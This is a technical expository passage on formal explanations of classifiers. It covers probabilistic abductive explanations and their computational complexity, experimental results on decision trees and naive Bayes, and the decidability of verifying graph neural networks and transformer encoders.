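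No animal in the dataset has both milk and feathers, so much of this length may only prevent clashes over animals that don't exist. Amgoud and colleagues' axiom forbids a clash on any combination of features, while Cooper and Amgoud's version forbids it only on inputs that satisfy the constraints. Under the constraint that no animal has both, milk and feathers would not clash. But other clashes involve real animals. If milk explains why a mouse is a mammal and laying eggs explains why an eagle is not, the platypus fits both.

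A surrogate classifier can give shorter explanations that do not clash. Amgoud and colleagues train a decision tree that agrees with the original classifier on the whole sample, then explain the tree's decisions over all combinations of feature values. For the zoo animals, the tree tests for milk first and classifies every animal that has it as a mammal. Milk is therefore enough to explain why the antelope is classified as a mammal, while any explanation for the crow must include the absence of milk.

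These explanations are true of the tree but may be false of the original classifier. Explanations produced without a tree can have the same problem, because Amgoud and colleagues prove that any clash-free set of valid explanations for a sample is correct for some classifier that agrees with the original on that sample. Suppose the sample contains only 110, whom the bank approved, and 010, whom it refused. "No guarantor" is then an irrefutable explanation for the refusal, and it is correct for a bank that approves exactly those applicants who have a guarantor. It is false of the bank in the example, which also approves 011, an applicant without a guarantor.

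## Explanations that hold with high probability

Excluding impossible inputs can shorten an explanation, but the result may still be too long to use. The first abductive explainer kept about 500 pixels to explain a single digit. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call size arguably the most visible drawback of exact explanations. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can take in seven items at once, give or take two. A smallest explanation would help, but finding one usually takes too long. They therefore study explanations that allow rare exceptions.

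### Sufficient with probability δ

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set S of features δ-relevant for an input v if

P(κ(x) = κ(v), given that x agrees with v on S) ≥ δ.

Here x is a random input and δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. They treat all inputs as equally likely, so the probability is the share of the remaining inputs that keep the class. If δ is 1, a δ-relevant set is an ordinary sufficient set. For loan applicant 111, the probabilities are as follows.

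| Features held at 1 | Inputs still possible | Approved | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| {2} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {3} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {1} | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If δ is 0.7, "steady income" is an acceptable explanation, even though the bank refuses applicant 010, who has a steady income. If δ is above 0.75, the minimal sets are again {1} and {2,3}, as in exact reasoning. If δ is below the overall approval rate, which is five of the eight inputs, the empty set qualifies, so with a δ of 0.6 an approved applicant gets no reason for the decision.

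### When holding a feature lowers the probability

Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, but adding them to a δ-relevant set can take it below the threshold. The deletion algorithm can therefore fail. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 unless x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the input to explain is (1,1).

| Features held | Inputs still possible | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 3/4 |
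| {1} | 10, 11 | 1/2 |
| {2} | 01, 11 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 11 | 1 |

Suppose δ is 0.7 and the deletion algorithm tests feature 2 first. The set {1} has a probability of 1/2, which is below δ, so the algorithm keeps feature 2. It then frees feature 1, because {2} has a probability of 1, and returns {2}. But the empty set has a probability of 3/4, which is above δ, so no feature was needed.

In exact reasoning, a counterexample means that the feature can never be freed. Here, the counterexample 10 also stays in the region, but freeing feature 1 adds 00 and 01, which both belong to class 1 and raise its share above the threshold.

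Izza and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of minimality. A δ-relevant set is locally minimal if removing any single feature makes it no longer δ-relevant, and minimal if no proper subset is δ-relevant. The two coincide when δ is 1. Izza and colleagues present a single deletion pass as a way to compute a locally minimal set, but it can fail, as in the example, where feature 2 can still be removed after the pass. Repeating the pass until it removes no more features fixes this, and takes at most about m² checks for m features.

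A locally minimal set may still contain a smaller δ-relevant one. Suppose two features can each be red, green or blue, and a classifier outputs 1 if both are red or neither is. For the input (red, red), the probability that the classifier outputs 1 is 1 with both features held fixed, 1/3 with one held fixed and 5/9 with neither held fixed. If δ is 0.5, freeing just one feature takes the probability below δ, but freeing both does not. Proving minimality therefore requires ruling out every proper subset, not just those that lack one feature.

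### The cost of short explanations

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a circuit has a δ-relevant set of at most k features is NP^PP-complete for any δ in [1/2, 1). The NP part comes from choosing among exponentially many sets, and the PP part comes from checking one set. In exact reasoning, one counterexample is enough to reject a set, but checking a δ-relevant set requires determining whether enough inputs keep the class. This is essentially a counting problem, so an ordinary verifier is not enough.

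NP^PP contains Σ₂ᴾ, the complexity class of finding a smallest exact explanation. So although tolerating exceptions makes explanations shorter, it does not make the smallest one easier to find in the worst case. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding a smallest explanation that tolerates exceptions is also NP^PP-hard for ReLU networks.

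Finding a set close in size to the smallest is also hard. An algorithm that always returns all d features gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α), for any α above 0, unless P = NP (every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm). For 1,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500.

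The proof builds a classifier from a logical formula and a long list of extra features. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every feature on the list is 1. The input to explain consists entirely of 1s. Several features stand for each variable of the formula, and the variable is true only if all of them are 1. Fixing these features at 1 makes the variable true, and setting them at random makes it almost always false. If some assignment satisfies the formula, fixing a fairly small set of features therefore produces that assignment, and so class 1, with high probability. If no assignment does, only the long list can produce class 1, so a δ-relevant set must contain nearly all of it. An algorithm that could tell whether the smallest δ-relevant set is small or large could therefore decide whether any given formula is satisfiable.

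These are worst-case results for general circuits and networks. For a decision tree, counting is easy, but choosing the features is still hard. Marcelo Arenas and colleagues prove in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds even a minimal δ-relevant set for a tree when δ is below 1. When δ = 1, the deletion algorithm finds one in polynomial time.

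Linear classifiers have the opposite difficulty. If all features are binary and both values are equally likely, a best set of each size holds the features whose values contribute the most points to the decision, but the probability is hard to compute. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel show that an approximate version of the problem can be solved efficiently for these classifiers.

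### Exact counts and samples

For a decision tree, an explainer can calculate the probability exactly by counting the inputs on each path and adding the counts, because every input follows exactly one path. Suppose a tree for the loan rule tests the guarantor first, then the income, then the record, and the explanation fixes x2 at 1.

| Path | Class | Inputs with x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | approve | 2 |
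| x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | refuse | 0 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1 | approve | 1 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | refuse | 1 |

Three of the four inputs lead to approval, so the probability is exactly 3/4. The count for each path is a product with one factor per feature, so the work grows with the size of the tree rather than with the number of inputs.

For naive Bayes classifiers, Izza and colleagues count how many combinations of features give each total score. The points version of the loan rule requires at least 2 points. If the income is held fixed, the total starts at 1. The guarantor adds 0 or 2 points and the record adds 0 or 1, so the final total is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each from one combination. Three of these four totals meet the requirement. In a larger classifier, many combinations share a total, so a table of totals is much shorter than a list of inputs.

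This method needs whole-number scores, and its running time grows with their size. Izza and colleagues therefore round the scores to three decimal places and scale them up to whole numbers. They report a negligible loss of accuracy from this. Their probabilities are exact for the rounded classifier but may be slightly off for the original.

Sampling works for any classifier that one can run. Wäldchen and colleagues analyse a simple test that allows a margin γ below the threshold. It draws n random inputs that agree with v on S and answers "yes" if at least a share δ − γ/2 of them keep the class. If

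n ≥ 2 ln(3)/γ²,

the test gives the right answer with a probability of at least 2/3 whenever the true probability is at least δ or below δ − γ. Between these values, either answer is acceptable. A margin of 0.05 requires 879 samples, however many features there are. By the same inequality, 11,053 samples reduce the chance of error to one in a million.

A sampled guarantee involves two probabilities. With δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.05, a "yes" means that the class holds for at least 90% of the remaining inputs, with a small chance that even this is false. That chance of error accumulates over repeated checks. One deletion pass over 784 pixels makes 784 checks, so an error rate of one in a million per check gives a chance of up to about 0.08% that at least one answer is wrong. An exact count involves only the first probability. No number of random samples can establish δ = 1, because they may all miss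 a rare exception.

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) warns that approximate computation may lose the formal guarantee. In experiments by Izza and colleagues, Anchor, which relies on sampling, was run with a target precision of 0.95. Its average precision, measured by exact counting, was below that target on six of seven decision trees, even with uniformly sampled data.

### How much shorter the explanations become

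Izza and colleagues tested their method on decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and decision diagrams, using a laptop. For the trees, they explained up to 500 decisions on each of seven datasets. They first measured how much freeing each feature lowers the probability, then ran the deletion algorithm starting with the feature that mattered least. They also used the solver Z3 to find smallest sets. The table shows the average lengths from the deletion algorithm, then the time taken to find a smallest set.

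| Dataset | Tests on the tree's path | Exact | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.9 | Seconds for a smallest set, exact / δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 10.7 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 2.34 / 5.36 |
| dermatology | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.35 / 0.37 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| letter | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 16.06 / 18.28 |
| soybean | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
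| spambase (junk mail) | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.23 / 2.16 |
| texture | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.01 / 2.19 |

For most of these trees, there is little reason to lower the threshold below 1. Lowering it to 0.95 shortened explanations by less than one feature on average on every dataset except spambase. It didn't save time either. The deletion algorithm took about 0.01 seconds or less at every threshold, including δ = 1, and smallest sets took longer to find at 0.95 than at 1 on all seven datasets.

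The deletion algorithm's theoretical weakness had little effect in practice. Between 96.4% and 100% of its sets were minimal, and the smallest sets had at most 0.2 fewer features on average.

Naive Bayes classifiers benefited much more. Their exact explanations averaged more than ten features on four of the ten datasets. The explainer shortened only explanations longer than a target length, which was seven features in the results below.

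| Dataset | Features | Exact | δ = 0.98 | δ = 0.9 | Share with at most seven features, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agaricus | 23 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 95% |
| mushroom | 23 | 10.7 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 96% |
| chess | 37 | 12.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 64% |
| kr-vs-kp | 37 | 12.2 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 64% |

The averages for the two chess datasets make the explanations look shorter than many of them are, since more than a third still had over seven features. Shortening took 0.33 seconds on average across all datasets and settings. Izza and colleagues report no times for the exact explanations, but the explainer computes an exact explanation first and then shortens it, so the relaxation can only add time.

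A likely reason for the larger gain is that an exact explanation of a linear classifier must hold even if every free feature takes the value least favorable to the decision, which rarely happens by chance. At the bank that requires ten of twenty criteria, an exact explanation for an applicant who meets all twenty needs ten. If each criterion outside the explanation is equally likely to be met or not, an explanation with six criteria holds with probability 0.97 and one with five holds with probability 0.94.

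For decision diagrams, explanations at δ = 0.95 shrank from 4.6 to 3.8 features on one of six datasets and barely changed in length on the others. At δ = 0.9, they shrank from three features to two on another dataset, but only from 7.9 to 7.4 of nine features for lending decisions. Finding a smallest set for a lending decision took more than 20 seconds, while the deletion algorithm took about 1.5 seconds. At least 94.6% of the deletion algorithm's sets were minimal.

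None of these experiments involved neural networks, whose explanations are often the longest. Bassan and colleagues train a network to output a set of features along with each class. During training, they run the network a second time with these features held fixed and the others replaced, for instance by random values, and penalise it if the class changes or the set is large. This avoids a slow search after training, and they report short explanations with little loss of accuracy. But the penalty only encourages the sets to be sufficient, so guaranteeing that a particular set reaches a threshold still requires counting or sampling.

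### What a probability leaves open

An adversary can look for the exceptions even if they are rare. Suppose an explanation of a black-and-white image leaves 700 pixels free and holds with probability 0.999. The remaining 0.1% can contain more than 10^207 images of another class. Random changes would seldom hit one, but a search that follows the gradient might find one quickly. Bassan and colleagues consider strict sufficiency particularly useful in safety-critical systems, where a single exception may be crucial.

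Explanations can also contradict each other, as they can when an explainer checks only a sample. With δ = 0.75, "steady income" explains the approval of 111, and "no guarantor" explains the refusal of 001, because the bank refuses three of the four applicants without one. Applicant 011 has a steady income and no guarantor, so one explanation supports approval and the other supports refusal.

Like the precision of Anchor's rules, the probability depends on the assumed distribution. Suppose half of a branch's applicants have a clean record, independently of whether they have a guarantor. The probability for "steady income" is then 0.95 if 90% have a guarantor, but 0.6 if only 20% do. An exact explanation depends on which inputs can occur, but not on how often they do.

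The uniform distribution in Izza and colleagues' experiments makes the counting manageable, but real emails and loan applicants don't follow it. Bassan and colleagues raise a related concern about methods that combine fixed features with replacement values, since the resulting inputs may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. If an explanation fixes part of a handwritten digit and the other pixels are random, most of the resulting images look like static. A network might assign nearly all of them to the same class, so the explanation could have a high probability and still be a poor guide to how the network classifies real digits.

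## Graph neural networks: one logic for verification and explanation, and its limits

All the classifiers so far have a fixed list of features. A graph neural network, or GNN, classifies graphs, which consist of vertices joined by edges and can be of any size. A vertex might stand for a person in a social network or an atom in a molecule, and each vertex has its own features. In each layer, the network adds up the values of a vertex's neighbours (aggregation), then computes new values for the vertex from this sum and the vertex's old values (combination). After the last layer, it either classifies one vertex, for instance to decide whether to recommend a person, or adds up the values of all vertices to classify the whole graph, for instance as a toxic molecule. Because graphs can be of any size, a claim about every input covers infinitely many graphs, even if every feature is 0 or 1.

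### The logic K#

*A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to replace a GNN from one family with a logical formula. These networks classify single vertices, have features of 0 or 1 and use only integer weights. Their activation function is the truncated ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, min(1, z)). For an integer z, σ(z) is 1 if z ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise. Every feature the network computes is therefore 0 or 1, and a formula can state when it is 1.

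The formulas belong to a logic called K#, which adds linear inequalities to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The inequalities can contain two kinds of counts. The term 1_φ is 1 if φ is true at the current vertex and 0 if not, and #φ is the number of neighbours at which φ is true. If edges have a direction, a vertex's neighbours are those its edges point to. In one example, a network should recommend exactly those people who have at least one musician friend and at most a third of whose friends play the tuba:

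(#musician ≥ 1) ∧ (#⊤ ≥ 3 × #tubaplayer)

The symbol ⊤ is true everywhere, so #⊤ counts all friends. Comparing counts makes K# more expressive than standard modal logic, which can express only that something holds at some neighbour or at all of them. Even first-order logic cannot express "more neighbours play the tuba than the piano".

### Translating a small network

Suppose the bank now also looks at the guarantors. It draws a graph of people, with an edge from each applicant to each of the applicant's guarantors. It approves applicants who have both a steady income (s) and a clean record (r), and applicants with at least one guarantor who has both. A network with two layers can compute this rule:

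a(u) = σ(s(u) + r(u) − 1)

b(u) = σ(a(u) + the sum of a(v) over all guarantors v of u)

The bank approves u if b(u) ≥ 1. To translate the network, we replace each of the vertex's own values with a term of the form 1_φ, each sum over neighbours with a term of the form #φ, and each σ(z) with the statement z ≥ 1:

A = (1_s + 1_r − 1 ≥ 1)

B = (1_A + #A ≥ 1)

A is true of people who have a steady income and a clean record. B is true of an applicant if A is true of the applicant or at least one guarantor, so B describes exactly the people the bank approves.

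A occurs twice in B, and in a deep network such repetitions could make the formula exponentially long. Nunn and colleagues store each repeated formula only once, so the translation takes polynomial time. They also translate any K# formula into a network. An earlier paper, *A Modal Logic for Explaining some Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn and Schwarzentruber, 2023), suggests correcting a trained network by translating it into a formula, adding a requirement, and translating the result back into a network.

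Fractional weights make the translation harder. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2025) shows that if all weights are multiples of 1/10, the values after three layers are multiples of 1/1,000. The formula then needs a separate case for each of up to 1,000 positive values, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Robustness and explanation as one question

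A formula is satisfiable if it is true at some vertex of some graph. To verify that the bank approves everyone in a region, one writes the region as a formula R and checks whether R ∧ ¬B is satisfiable. Any graph that satisfies it is a counterexample.

Take an applicant without a steady income who has three guarantors, all with steady incomes and clean records. Would the bank still approve her if any two of the guarantors lost their jobs or fell into arrears? The region is

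¬s ∧ (#⊤ = 3) ∧ (#A ≥ 1).

If B is false, #A must be 0, which contradicts the last condition. R ∧ ¬B is therefore unsatisfiable, so the approval is robust to these changes. If all three guarantors can change, the last condition no longer applies and a counterexample exists.

The same test checks an abductive explanation. Suppose another applicant has a steady income, a clean record and one guarantor. The formula s ∧ r ∧ ¬B is unsatisfiable, so her income and record are sufficient, whatever guarantors she has. The explanation is also minimal. Neither feature can be dropped, because s ∧ ¬B and r ∧ ¬B are both satisfiable, for example by applicants who have no guarantors and lack the other feature. The deletion algorithm works as before.

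Nunn and colleagues associate abductive explanations with a stricter test, in which the explanation must be equivalent to the network's formula. "Steady income and clean record" fails this test because the bank also approves people because of their guarantors. Equivalence is the right test for a description of the whole classifier, but a reason for one decision only has to imply the class.

### What PSPACE-completeness means

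Nunn and colleagues prove that satisfiability in K# is PSPACE-complete. They prove the same for deciding whether a network's formula implies, follows from, is equivalent to or is compatible with a given formula. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, though it may need exponential time.

For robustness, this means a sound and complete verifier that always finishes is possible, even though there are infinitely many graphs. But the problem is probably harder than for ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs, where it is NP-complete. A counterexample may also be too large to write out, since even a short formula can require a node to have a billion neighbours.

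For explanations, this means that each query of the deletion algorithm is in PSPACE. Even finding a smallest sufficient set from a given list of conditions is in PSPACE, because a program can test the sets one at a time and reuse the same memory. It may still have to test exponentially many sets.

Even checking whether a network approves every possible applicant is PSPACE-hard, because any K# formula can be turned into a network in polynomial time.

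The main difficulty for an algorithm is that the counts depend on each other. For example, the guarantors with and without a steady income must add up to the same total as those with and without a clean record. Nunn and Schwarzentruber therefore divide the neighbours into groups, one for each combination of the counted formulas, and treat the size of each group as an unknown. With d formulas there are 2^d groups. Their 2023 algorithm went through all of them, and the bound they proved for it was weaker than PSPACE.

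Schwarzentruber's lecture notes give an algorithm that needs far fewer groups. Eisenbrand and Shmonin proved that if the inequalities have a solution, they have one with at most 2d log₂(4d) nonempty groups. For 20 counted formulas, this means at most 252 groups instead of 1,048,576. The algorithm guesses which groups to use, checks the inequalities, and then tests one neighbour from each group in turn. Schwarzentruber proves that some sequence of guesses leads the algorithm to accept a formula if and only if some graph satisfies the formula. He lists an efficient implementation as an open problem.

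### Where verification becomes impossible

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, study GNNs that use the ordinary, unbounded ReLU and classify whole graphs. They prove that robustness is undecidable for these networks if the region can include graphs of any size, with enough edges per vertex and sufficiently expressive features. No program can correctly answer every such query.

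Sälzer and Lange's proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, a standard undecidable problem. Given a set of tiles, each with one word at the top and one at the bottom, the problem is to decide whether some row of them, with repeats allowed, spells the same text along both edges. Suppose one tile has "a" above "ab" and another has "ba" above "a". Placed in that order, they spell "aba" along both edges. For other sets of tiles the shortest solution may be extremely long, and no program can always tell whether one exists. Sälzer and Lange encode rows of tiles as graphs and construct a network that outputs exactly 0 for some graph if and only if the tiles have a solution. A program that could always tell whether a network can output 0 would therefore solve Post's problem.

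A program can still find a counterexample, if there is one, by going through all graph shapes in order of size. Once the vertices and edges are fixed, the GNN is an ordinary ReLU network, which a complete verifier can check. But if the property is true, the search never ends.

No sound verifier for these networks can prove every true robustness property, even with unlimited time. If one could, we could run it alongside the search for counterexamples, and one of the two would always finish. Together they would decide every query, which is impossible.

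This limit doesn't apply to the usual robustness question for GNNs, which allows only a limited number of changes to one given graph. Sälzer and Lange also prove that verification is decidable for networks that classify single vertices if each vertex has a limited number of neighbours. A two-layer network uses information only from vertices at most two edges away. If each vertex has at most ten neighbours, that is at most 101 vertices including the one it classifies, or 911 with three layers, so there are finitely many graph shapes to check.

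Later work shows more precisely which properties of a GNN cause the difficulty. The table combines results that Schwarzentruber reports, many from a 2024 paper by Michael Benedikt and colleagues. A global readout lets every vertex use a sum over the whole graph. The initial features are 0 or 1.

| Activation | Global readout? | Edges with a direction | Edges without a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
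| Truncated ReLU | no | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ReLU | no | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Truncated ReLU | yes | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| ReLU | yes | undecidable | undecidable |

NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponential time to check a proposed solution. It is proven that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-complete problem, while for NP-complete problems this is only believed. If the number of layers is bounded, the NEXPTIME-complete case without a readout becomes NP-complete.

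The undecidable cases arise because the network can multiply whole numbers of any size. No algorithm can decide whether equations that use addition and multiplication have a solution in whole numbers, a result known from Hilbert's tenth problem. With a truncated ReLU and a global readout, a graph can represent each number as a group of vertices. To express 6 = 2 × 3, the network requires each vertex in the group of two to have as many neighbours in the group of six as there are vertices in the group of three, and each vertex in the group of six to have exactly one neighbour in the group of two. The direction of the edges matters because the vertices at both ends of an edge have to count each other. With an ordinary ReLU, vertices can also store large counts as values.

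Real networks store numbers with a fixed number of bits. Schwarzentruber reports a 2025 result that verifying such networks is PSPACE-complete if they have no readout and a width of n bits adds n to the input size.

Simpler networks can take much less computation to explain. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, study networks with no activation functions between layers, so each class's score is a linear function of the features. They classify documents in a citation network by the words in each document and its neighbours, and use the deletion algorithm to find minimal explanations in polynomial time.

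The guarantee covers only the removal of words. Suppose three words contribute 3, 2 and −1 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival. The first word is sufficient, because even if the second disappears and the third stays, the lead is 2. But if a word that contributes −4 appeared, the lead could fall to −2. Cavalcante and Rocha describe their explanations as sufficient whatever values the other features take, but their test doesn't cover words absent from the original documents. It also leaves the edges of the graph unchanged.

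### Transformers

A similar problem arises for language models because their inputs can vary in length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the basic question of whether a transformer encoder accepts any input. The encoder reads a sequence of symbols and computes a vector for each position. In each layer, an attention mechanism scores the other positions and uses the scores to compute a weighted average of their vectors.

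Robustness and explanation again reduce to satisfiability. Suppose an encoder filters spam, and someone claims that two suspicious words are enough for it to reject a message. The claim is true exactly when the encoder accepts no message containing both words.

Sälzer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is undecidable for encoders that compute attention scores with a small ReLU network, can put all their attention on the highest-scoring positions, and have detailed numerical information about each position. The proof encodes a tiling problem, in which tiles with matching edges have to fill an area of unbounded size. These encoders can check whether a sequence describes a correct tiling.

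| Restriction | Result |
|---|---|
| None | undecidable |
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length | undecidable |
| Input has at most n symbols, n written in unary | NP-complete |
| Input has at most n symbols, n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, position information repeats periodically | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, any position information | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

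Logarithmic precision doesn't help, probably because it provides enough bits to give every position its own number. With a fixed number of bits, the network can distinguish only finitely many positions, which has much the same effect as limiting the length.

The two results for a limited length differ only in how one writes the limit. In unary, a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks, so the input to the problem is as long as the sequences the program must consider. In binary, the same limit takes ten digits, and each extra digit doubles the possible length.

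Deployed transformers have a maximum input length and a fixed number of bits, so verifying them is decidable. The vision transformers in the 2025 verification competition, for instance, classify images of a fixed size. But a decidable problem can still be far too large to solve by brute force. A vocabulary of 50,000 symbols gives about 10^4699 sequences of length 1,000. Sälzer and colleagues note that their results do not rule out incomplete methods, which include the existing transformer verifiers they survey.

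### Soundness and completeness of an axiom system

In logic, a proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving formulas from them. The system is sound if it derives only valid formulas, and complete if it derives every valid formula.

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, give such a system for classifiers with binary features. In their logic, the formula [X]φ means that φ is true of every possible input that agrees with the current one on the features in X. The formula ⟨X⟩φ means that φ is true of at least one such input. For loan applicant 111 under the bank's original rule, the statement that {2,3} is an abductive explanation of the approval becomes

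x2 ∧ x3 ∧ [{2,3}] approve ∧ ⟨{3}⟩ ¬approve ∧ ⟨{2}⟩ ¬approve.

The applicant has both features, which together guarantee approval, though neither does alone. The logic can also express bias. In Liu and Lorini's example, a bank refuses Alice, who is employed but owns no property, although it would have accepted a man who otherwise has the same features. The decision is biased because changing only her sex, a protected feature, can change the class.

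A formula is valid if it is true of every input of every classifier. Liu and Lorini's axioms state, among other things, that every input has at least one class and at most one, that inputs with the same features have the same class, and that whatever is true of all inputs is true of the current one. From these axioms one can derive, for example, that

[{1}] approve ∧ [{2}] refuse

is never true. The current input agrees with itself on every feature, so [{1}] approve implies that its class is "approve", and [{2}] refuse implies that it is "refuse". An axiom rules out having both.

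The explanation of applicant 111's approval is not valid in this sense, because another bank might decide differently. Proving it requires the bank's rule as a premise. The rule is enough to derive that {2,3} is sufficient, but not that it is minimal. Because Liu and Lorini allow some combinations of features to be impossible, proving minimality also requires the premise that applicants 001 and 010, the counterexamples to {3} and {2}, can occur.

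Soundness guarantees that no derivation leads from true premises to a false explanation. Completeness guarantees that every explanation that follows from the premises can be derived. Liu and Lorini prove both for any finite number of features. They also prove both for infinitely many features, after removing the axiom that inputs with the same features have the same class, because stating it would require an infinitely long formula.

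Such a theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find derivations. A program could generate derivations one by one until it found the right one, but this could take impossibly long, and if the formula isn't valid, the program would never stop. Liu and Lorini prove separately that satisfiability in their logic is decidable. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of features is fixed, and is NEXPTIME-complete if the number is unlimited. The polynomial bound concerns only the length of the formula. With three features and two classes, there are 6,560 possible classifiers, including those for which some inputs cannot occur, and a program can try them all. With ten features, there are more than 10^488, which is too many to try.

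No sound and complete axiom system whose derivations a program can check exists for the robustness of graph classifiers on graphs of any size. If one did, a program could generate all its derivations and eventually prove every true robustness property, which Sälzer and Lange's result rules out. For K#, where satisfiability is decidable, Schwarzentruber lists finding a good proof system as an open problem.

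A theorem about the axioms of Liu and Lorini's logic does not guarantee that a program using the logic is correct, because the code that searches for derivations can still contain mistakes. As with verifiers, a proof checker can catch such mistakes, but it cannot check whether the premises describe the software the bank runs.
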